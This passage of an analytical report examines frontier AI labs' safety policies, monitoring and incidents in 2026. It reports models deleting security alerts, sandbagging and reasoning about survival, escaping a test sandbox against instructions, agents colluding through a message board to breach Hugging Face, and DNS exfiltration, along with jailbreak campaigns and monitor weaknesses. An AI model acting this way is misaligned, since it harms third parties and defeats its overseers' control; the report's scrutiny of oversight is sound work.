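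Karnofsky says staff at Anthropic had long been confused about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". Others had always thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without the egress controls.

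Neither reading is flattering to Anthropic. If the strict one was right, Anthropic changed the rule when it couldn't comply in time. The rule had required little if the lenient one was right, and the most prominent new security measure went beyond it. The old text favors the strict reading because it mentioned employees without excluding those with access.

We would expect this from a hurried lab that drops hidden work first. Customers couldn't notice the change, and the revision didn't change the standard for misuse safeguards. Karnofsky also confirms that time was a constraint, though he doesn't say that a rival caused it. Opus 4 came out two days after Google's annual developer conference began, but also on the day of Anthropic's own developer conference, which the company had scheduled in advance. Nobody has published a message showing why the launch couldn't wait for better protection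 against insiders.

### Pressure on the risk assessments

The next level, ASL-4, was much harder to meet. Most people understood it to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long-shot projects or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon, and the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared.

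He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

If he is right, we would expect Anthropic to be quick to declare a threshold crossed when it had the safeguards ready, and slow when crossing meant a pause. The Opus 4 decision fits the first half of this prediction, because Anthropic chose caution despite its uncertainty about biological weapons risk when ASL-3 was achievable.

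The best published evidence for the second half concerns AI research. The old policy set one threshold at a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one at a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to non-public material, and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion.

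Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey covered too few people, that the questions were too coarse, and that their framing could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that came out after the model's release, including its own tests. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated version, repeats the criticism.

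Anthropic relied on weak evidence to reach a conclusion that suited it, though the conclusion was probably correct. The miscounted answer also favored Anthropic, but a single error doesn't prove a motive. Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment by the time it published the report, so fear of triggering a pause can't fully explain the weak analysis. A simpler explanation is that nobody has a good test for this capability.

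METR found a similar problem in Anthropic's next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. According to the security blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer informative because the models scored near the top. Removing the threat of a pause may have made the assessment more honest, but it didn't make it easier to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

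### Version 3.0

Anthropic released the third version of its policy on February 24, 2026. These are the main changes that Williams and Freund describe:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Weight security beyond ASL-3 | A commitment by Anthropic, loosely defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
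| AI that automates research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable | One threshold, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Overall risk assessment | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of specific, nonbinding goals |

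The security recommendation is for RAND Security Level 4, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. RAND, a research organization, has defined five levels and says the fifth is "currently not possible". Anthropic now promises stronger protections than its present ones only if other companies adopt them too or it has a clear lead.

Anthropic names competition as a reason for the change, arguing that if it slowed down to build safeguards while others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry reduced a commitment to hidden work, but it concerns the whole race to build powerful AI, not a particular launch. Karnofsky began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before it appeared, so the cluster of releases in the month it appeared can't have prompted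 it. Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold.

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that Anthropic gave up work it hadn't done yet but did not lower any safeguard it already had. It promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what others do.

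The remaining commitments are uneven. For weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers, access controls and weight security. For a model that could sabotage the company from within, it promises to describe the model's capabilities and its own monitoring, but sets no standard for that monitoring. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had already written in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with misuse by people. Part of the reason is that biology was the first area in which Anthropic could no longer rule out a serious risk.

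Much of the work in the roadmap is hidden from outsiders. Its goals include ambitious information security research and central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress. Karnofsky expects the grades to motivate staff because missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He compares it to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record. That is plausible when it is clear whether a goal has been met, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has achieved something like better security records.

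Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. The commenter who doubted the classifiers reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. The commenter had warned them that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, but concedes that people easily got the impression that it was a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible.

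Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They became more positive because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred openness about that to a promise nobody would keep. They value the risk reports for covering internal models, but note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. Such a promise would have addressed the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had with computing power.

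### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's earlier promises had always depended on its rivals to some extent. Here is how the companies' clauses compare:

| Policy | When it applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, second version | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and must press the US government to act |
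| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements, if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Strong evidence that a rival has more effective safeguards | Must make a significant effort to match them, if the cost is comparable |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's second one in one respect, since it applies only after a rival has released a system, while Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. Under either clause, a rival's carelessness could justify weaker protections. The 2026 clause works in the opposite direction, and Williams and Freund praise it for supporting a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's best safety measures.

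But a company can only match safeguards it knows about, and Karnofsky writes that Anthropic finds it very hard to learn what safeguards its competitors have. The promise will therefore mostly apply to visible measures, unless companies publish more about the rest. Karnofsky expects companies to race to match the "visible aspects" of one another's good practices. The limit on cost weakens the promise further, because Anthropic can decline to copy anything expensive.

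### A separate document for the law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so an ambitious promise in one of those frameworks can become a legal liability. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, criticized Anthropic for being the first company to create such a document. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin thinks it is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied that both the compliance framework and the new RSP were necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular.

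Both of them may be right. A company could support the law and still want to keep its own plans out of court, especially plans for research whose outcome it can't predict. If regulators could fine Anthropic for missing a goal in its roadmap, it would probably publish easier goals. But the separation means that California can't easily enforce the commitments that involve the most hidden work. Legal pressure in this case encouraged thorough paperwork but did little to protect the work itself. OpenAI made the same separation in May 2026.

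### METR looks at the monitoring

Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a risk report only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text. Anthropic invited METR to review its reports before this was required. One of these reviews covers internal monitoring.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains a long appendix on how it monitors internal use of its models. Automated systems review the models' actions afterward, and other measures, such as isolating the models from sensitive systems, are meant to block harmful actions as they happen. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among its disclosures a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

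Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

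They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published account of this hidden safeguard therefore made the company look better than the full account did. Signaling would explain the omission, but a careful company might also leave out the examples for security reasons, since a list of what the monitors missed would help anyone trying to get past them, including a future model that had read it.

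Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the report, so they didn't inspect the monitoring systems themselves, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, and a company concerned only with appearances probably would have, given the unflattering findings. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

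Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company computers and desks, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in Japanese in *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators staff-level internal access*. METR's first results under broader access, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks later. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Competition therefore limited what the public could check, since Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other AI developers move faster.

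## GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards for internal use

METR read examples that weren't public and learned that Anthropic's internal monitoring was weaker than it looked. OpenAI disclosed a similar weakness itself when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can work through long programming tasks on its own, on February 5, 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers both misuse safeguards, which guard against customers who want to hack someone, and misalignment safeguards, which guard against the model itself acting against OpenAI. The misuse safeguards were ready at launch, but the misalignment safeguards were not. Because both had the same launch date and the same rival, this launch allows a closer comparison of visible and hidden safety work than two separate launches would.

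### A cautious rating

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, a rating it had never given before. OpenAI tested the model on hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and exercises in attacking a simulated company network. The model completed 12 of the 15 network exercises, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It succeeded on the web flaws 90% of the time, up from 87%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 34 problems and three attempts at each. It did no better than its predecessor on the puzzles.

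The evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that the model couldn't solve any of Irregular's hardest set of challenges, which required planning a multi-stage attack. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive proof of High capability but could not rule it out, and switched on the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic had done for biological weapons in 2025.

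In two of the network exercises, the model came across secrets that the designers had left exposed by mistake, and in one it used them to delete the alerts its own activity had set off. OpenAI had told it to attack a simulated network, so it wasn't disobeying, but the designers had not foreseen this route. After they closed it, the model kept trying similar ones.

### What was ready for misuse

OpenAI prepared four main safeguards against customers using the model for attacks. First, it trained the model to help with ordinary security work, hold back some details on riskier topics, and refuse to help damage other people's systems. Second, a two-stage monitor checks conversations as they happen. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether to block it. Third, OpenAI tracks flagged activity by account and can warn, restrict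 or ban the user. Fourth, customers who often need the riskier abilities, such as professionals who test companies' defenses, must verify their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard examples, including some that had fooled an earlier version:

| What the monitor checked | Recall (share of risky content it caught) | Precision (share of its alarms that were correct) |
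|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four alarms about the model's answers were false. OpenAI accepted this to miss fewer real attacks, although it meant interrupting some legitimate work. It also warned that many false alarms could delay discovering a real attacker. The monitor may catch a larger share of risky content in everyday use, where fewer cases are borderline.

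Expert red teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor. In one campaign of 1,375 hours, they found 6 universal jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on most of them. They averaged about 229 hours for each jailbreak that worked on all six, though OpenAI noticed that skilled groups were much faster. In the other campaign, they looked for content the monitor should have blocked and confirmed 132 missed cases in 2,151 hours, or about one every 16 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on 77.8% of the forbidden requests in a set OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries per request.

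OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed hardening but none of this should block the launch. It argued that jailbreaks are hard to find, that someone who finds one can still lose their account, and that the company can patch the holes it learns about. The UK result makes it less convincing that jailbreaks are hard to find. The red teamers had also worked with earlier models, ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January, though OpenAI thought switching to the new model was unlikely to change the results much.

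So the misuse safeguards did not stop everything, but OpenAI had built them, measured them and paid people to break them. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed full access for developers who wanted to build the model into their own software, because automated use at scale would be the most dangerous kind. This cost OpenAI some business, since those developers are paying customers and Anthropic was competing for them that same day.

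The system card has much less on protecting the model's weights, hidden work that the Preparedness Framework also requires at High. It covers this in two short paragraphs, one of which still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025. OpenAI evidently reused the text from an older card, which suggests that nobody expected readers to look closely. The lack of detail doesn't mean the security was poor, since publishing more would help thieves.

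### Monitoring after the fact

By then, OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for about five months. The monitoring grew out of work, done before the release of GPT-5, on reading models' written reasoning for signs of deception. By February it covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through the standard software setups. It apparently did not cover staff who connected a model to custom software.

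The monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions only afterward. OpenAI wrote in the card that such monitoring "does not protect against harm or prevent the subversion of other safeguards" well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses these internal reports to decide whether protections are sufficient, and there was one for the misuse safeguards.

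| | Misuse by customers | Misalignment in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| When the monitor acts | During the conversation, and it can block | Afterward |
| Published accuracy | Recall and precision | None |
| Published stress-testing | 3,526 hours, plus the UK institute | None |
| How OpenAI tested for the triggering capability | Three sets of tests with thresholds | Substitute tests and expert judgment |
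| What OpenAI did when unsure | Applied the safeguards | Did not treat the safeguards as required |

OpenAI thought the gap was tolerable because the model seemed unlikely to misbehave. The monitoring had found little sign of misalignment, and Apollo Research found low rates of covert behavior. But when Apollo told the model to sabotage another AI model in a simple simulation, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately answered science questions badly, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not test whether the model could hide sabotage from a monitor.

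### The complaint under SB 53

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's launch, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. Under that framework, a High cybersecurity rating triggers several protections, including safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

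OpenAI had addressed this point in a note in the system card before anyone raised it. The note said that OpenAI had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

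The idea behind the condition is sensible, since a model that can find security flaws but loses track of its plan after an hour would struggle to sabotage a company or copy itself elsewhere. But OpenAI wrote in the card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It was using stand-ins, including a public test of command-line tasks.

OpenAI applied cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber capability, but it went without misalignment safeguards because nobody had demonstrated dangerous autonomy, even though its tests for autonomy were worse. If it had applied the same cautious rule to autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards too. The card also contains some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the network exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model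 still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Improvement alone doesn't show that the model crossed a threshold, but OpenAI had no autonomy threshold to compare it with.

Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and rejected the claim of ambiguity, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed even unclear wording before the launch. OpenAI knows best what it meant, but the law is supposed to let outsiders rely on what a company has published. A note written after the problem came up, in a launch-day document, gave them no chance to object before the launch.

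California's attorney general could have settled the question, but the office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and it has announced no finding on the complaint since.

### From February to the breach in July

OpenAI's defense depended on its models lacking long-range autonomy, and that soon stopped being true inside the company. In May it announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using this model, it kept looking for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models had usually given up. Once, it spent an hour getting past the limits of its test environment to post its work on a public website, despite instructions to post only to an internal channel.

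OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. This kind of protection was missing in February. OpenAI built it within months of seeing a failure, but only for one model in limited use.

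Meanwhile, other models were in training without it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service, and some got onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know what it meant.

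On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents' activity knocked out the software service on July 4. OpenAI repaired it, tightened some controls, and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

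The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for answers to the test they were taking. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, drawing on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

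OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the main intrusion, and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it publicly. California's lawyers say OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own alert started the investigation, but even on that account Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first.

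Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI did not give Nolan specific answers about its safety ratings. The agents had pursued their goals for days, so it's hard to see how the February argument could have excused missing safeguards by then.

### Would the safeguards have mattered?

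GPT-5.3-Codex was not involved in the breach, so delaying its release in February would not by itself have prevented anything. The question is whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents by building the internal safeguards it lacked in February and extending them by July.

The agents' written reasoning would have given a monitor plenty to notice. One agent wrote that what they were doing to Hugging Face "is arguably unauthorized". In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the behavior as unsafe. OpenAI made this judgment about its own guardrails in hindsight, and detecting an attack doesn't by itself stop it. But the agents needed three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, so even a monitor that reviewed their work every few hours would have left time to shut them down, provided that someone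 acted on its warnings.

OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure how well the models could hack. A misuse filter that blocks hacking would ruin such a test. A monitor for escapes would not have to interfere, because it can let a model attack the assigned target and step in only when the model goes elsewhere. Testing therefore explains why the customer filters were off, but not why there was no effective monitoring for escapes.

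There are two reasons to doubt that the safeguards in dispute would have been enough. The first is that the February monitoring covered staff using Codex, while the breach began in automated evaluations on research computers. A monitor that blocked dangerous actions in Codex could have satisfied the Midas Project and still missed these agents. One could even argue that testing a model isn't "deployment", in which case the framework's rule didn't apply.

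The other is the response to warnings. On June 27 a tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated correctly identified the message board but let the evaluation run. A better monitor would have produced more such alerts, but someone would still have had to judge them serious enough to stop the evaluation. A letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. If so, an automatic pause would have helped more than additional alerts.

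The missing safeguards would plausibly have prevented the breach if they had covered evaluations and could halt a run without waiting for a person. They probably would have made no difference if they had been extended only to ordinary staff use. No independent party has tested this conclusion. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. Their review covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, so it left out what OpenAI saw in May.

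### What the authorities did

The breach fell outside SB 53's incident-reporting rules. A deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

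The state then used other powers. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state filed its lawsuit in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, assured the public that the tests were constantly monitored, and failed to follow its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims, but the accusation that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles the one the Midas Project made nine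 months earlier.

The February complaint concerned the right kind of safeguard, but it had no visible effect on OpenAI's practice before the breach. California's law required OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it, but OpenAI could decide what the framework meant, and the state said nothing publicly. The breach then harmed a company and drew national news coverage, which led to a subpoena within three months.

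### The more immediate risk, or the more visible one

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had prioritized misuse because, based on its threat modeling, it considered misuse the most immediate and important risk at this level of capability. That was a reasonable view in February, because criminals were certain to try the model and nobody had seen a model this capable attack its own developer. Techniques for preventing misuse were also further along. OpenAI modeled the two-stage monitor on one it had built for biology in July 2025, but it was still learning how to supervise agents that work for hours.

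The later breach involved stronger models, so it doesn't prove the ranking wrong. But in February OpenAI wrote that it should improve its protections for internal use "ahead of more capable systems". The agents reached Hugging Face's systems about five months later, so the protections were late by that standard.

OpenAI's actions would also fit the explanation that companies favor safeguards outsiders can see. Goldman's launch-day article described the automated monitoring of customers, the program for trusted users and the delay for developers, but didn't mention monitoring inside the company. The press reported the gap only after the Midas Project had read the card. OpenAI greatly expanded its internal monitoring in August, after the breach had made the weakness public.

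If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it would hardly have published the sentence that its critics now quote most effectively against it. Some of its work on misuse was also invisible to customers, who can't see a monitor's recall or the hours that red teamers put in, and who dislike the false alarms. Real priorities therefore explain better than signaling why misuse came first. They explain less well why OpenAI was cautious about uncertain hacking ability but relaxed about uncertain autonomy, since the same threat modeling lay behind both decisions. A missing misuse safeguard would have been obvious within days of the launch, whereas the missing internal safeguard affected no customer, and OpenAI needed only a note about wording to proceed without it.

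GPT-5.3-Codex launched on the same day as Opus 4.6, but the evidence that competition affected the timing is circumstantial. If the 22 other flagship launches that Segreto counted in the first half of 2026 had fallen on random weekdays, there would have been about a 16% chance of at least one landing on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. That is low enough to suspect that one company was watching the other. Goldman describes a close race between OpenAI and Anthropic over coding tools, which gives OpenAI a motive. But nobody has published OpenAI's original schedule or a message showing that someone moved the date because of Opus 4.6.

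The pace of releases over the whole period is a more plausible cause of the missing safeguards than a release date moved by a few days. OpenAI had been working on internal monitoring since about September 2025 and was still months from finishing. It launched both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within the next eleven weeks, and each launch needed its own safeguards for customers. If that work used the same engineers and computing power as internal monitoring, which had no deadline, the monitoring would have kept being delayed. OpenAI has not said how it divided these resources.

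The records that could show this may still become public. In August the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards for testing, including requests for more human monitoring. If staff asked for stronger monitoring in the winter of 2025–26, the records should show who refused and whether they mentioned a launch.

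## Releases held back in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as a rival's launch, with its safeguards for internal use unfinished. Between April and October, however, Anthropic withheld a finished model from general release, OpenAI slowed a launch, and both companies stopped part of their training, which labs in a simple race would not do. Both gave safety as the reason, and much of the work they did in the meantime was invisible to customers.

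### A finished model with no public launch

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. It reported a large improvement in the model's ability to find software weaknesses and write exploits, which are code that uses a weakness to break into a system. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that some of the flaws had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair their software first. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, points out that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, although few of its readers could use the model.

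On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, which answers them instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said at the launch that the company was deliberately being more conservative, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic held Mythos back from general sale for 63 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, so it had its newest model on general sale for 47 of those days. Anthropic kept selling its weaker Opus models, so it lost only the extra business that Mythos would have brought. Even so, a lab that cared only about competition would have released Mythos as soon as GPT-5.5 came out.

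### Safety, chips or publicity

Anthropic's stated reason for the wait makes sense only if the hacking claims were true. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most thorough outside review of the public evidence. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

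Some early doubts about Mythos Preview came from a mix-up between two versions of the model. Several comparisons that showed GPT-5.5 level with Mythos had used an early checkpoint, not the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found "a step up over previous frontier models", especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

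The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 well-known organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. In curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

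Defenders could repair the flaws whether the discoveries came from the model's ability or from the money spent on the search. The distinction matters more for judging whether Anthropic needed to restrict the model. If older models could find the same flaws, attackers could use those models too, so withholding Mythos gave less protection. But an attacker must also turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Epoch found a clear jump in that ability. The safety case for giving defenders a head start was therefore sound, though narrower than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

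Announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a skeptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50", although he had presented an alarmed video about the model a few days after the announcement. Epoch's later findings make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, but they can't rule out publicity as a motive, because a real breakthrough makes better publicity than an invented one. Publicity alone doesn't explain the restriction, though, because Anthropic could have had most of the attention, and the revenue it gave up, by announcing the model's strength and selling it the same day.

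A shortage of chips would also have led to a small launch, but it doesn't explain who got access. Large models are expensive to run, and a company that can't serve everyone has reason to present the limit as a precaution. Anthropic might have had more capacity by June. But a company short of chips would normally raise the price or start a waiting list. Anthropic instead chose partners who could use the model to secure important software, and subsidized them. Fable 5's safeguards also seem to sort requests by danger rather than cost, since the UK institute's attacks on them concerned finding and exploiting software flaws. A shortage may still have made it easier for Anthropic to wait, but measuring its effect would require knowing how much computing power the company could spare in April.

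### The withdrawal of June 12

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw it and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. The withdrawal is not evidence of restraint, because the company had no choice. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because they saw similar capabilities in it.

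The episode changes how to read later delays. After June, a lab that launched a model with strong hacking abilities risked losing it within days, so it gave up less by waiting than it would have in April. Washington had not yet taken on this role when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Axios credits the Mythos announcement itself with pushing the administration into it.

### What OpenAI stopped

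On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

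A second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to answer research questions from a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, the internet's address book, and sent a question through it to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, until October 1.

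Anthropic had also paused some work over the summer, but the pause became public only on September 1. The table compares the three pauses.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after incidents it disclosed in July | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; its own such tests, briefly; higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Other training; sales of existing models | New product features postponed; about 150 product engineers moved to security and related teams |
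| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, with no end date | Smaller training runs and tests; other research; product work | Delays to research; extra computing for monitoring |
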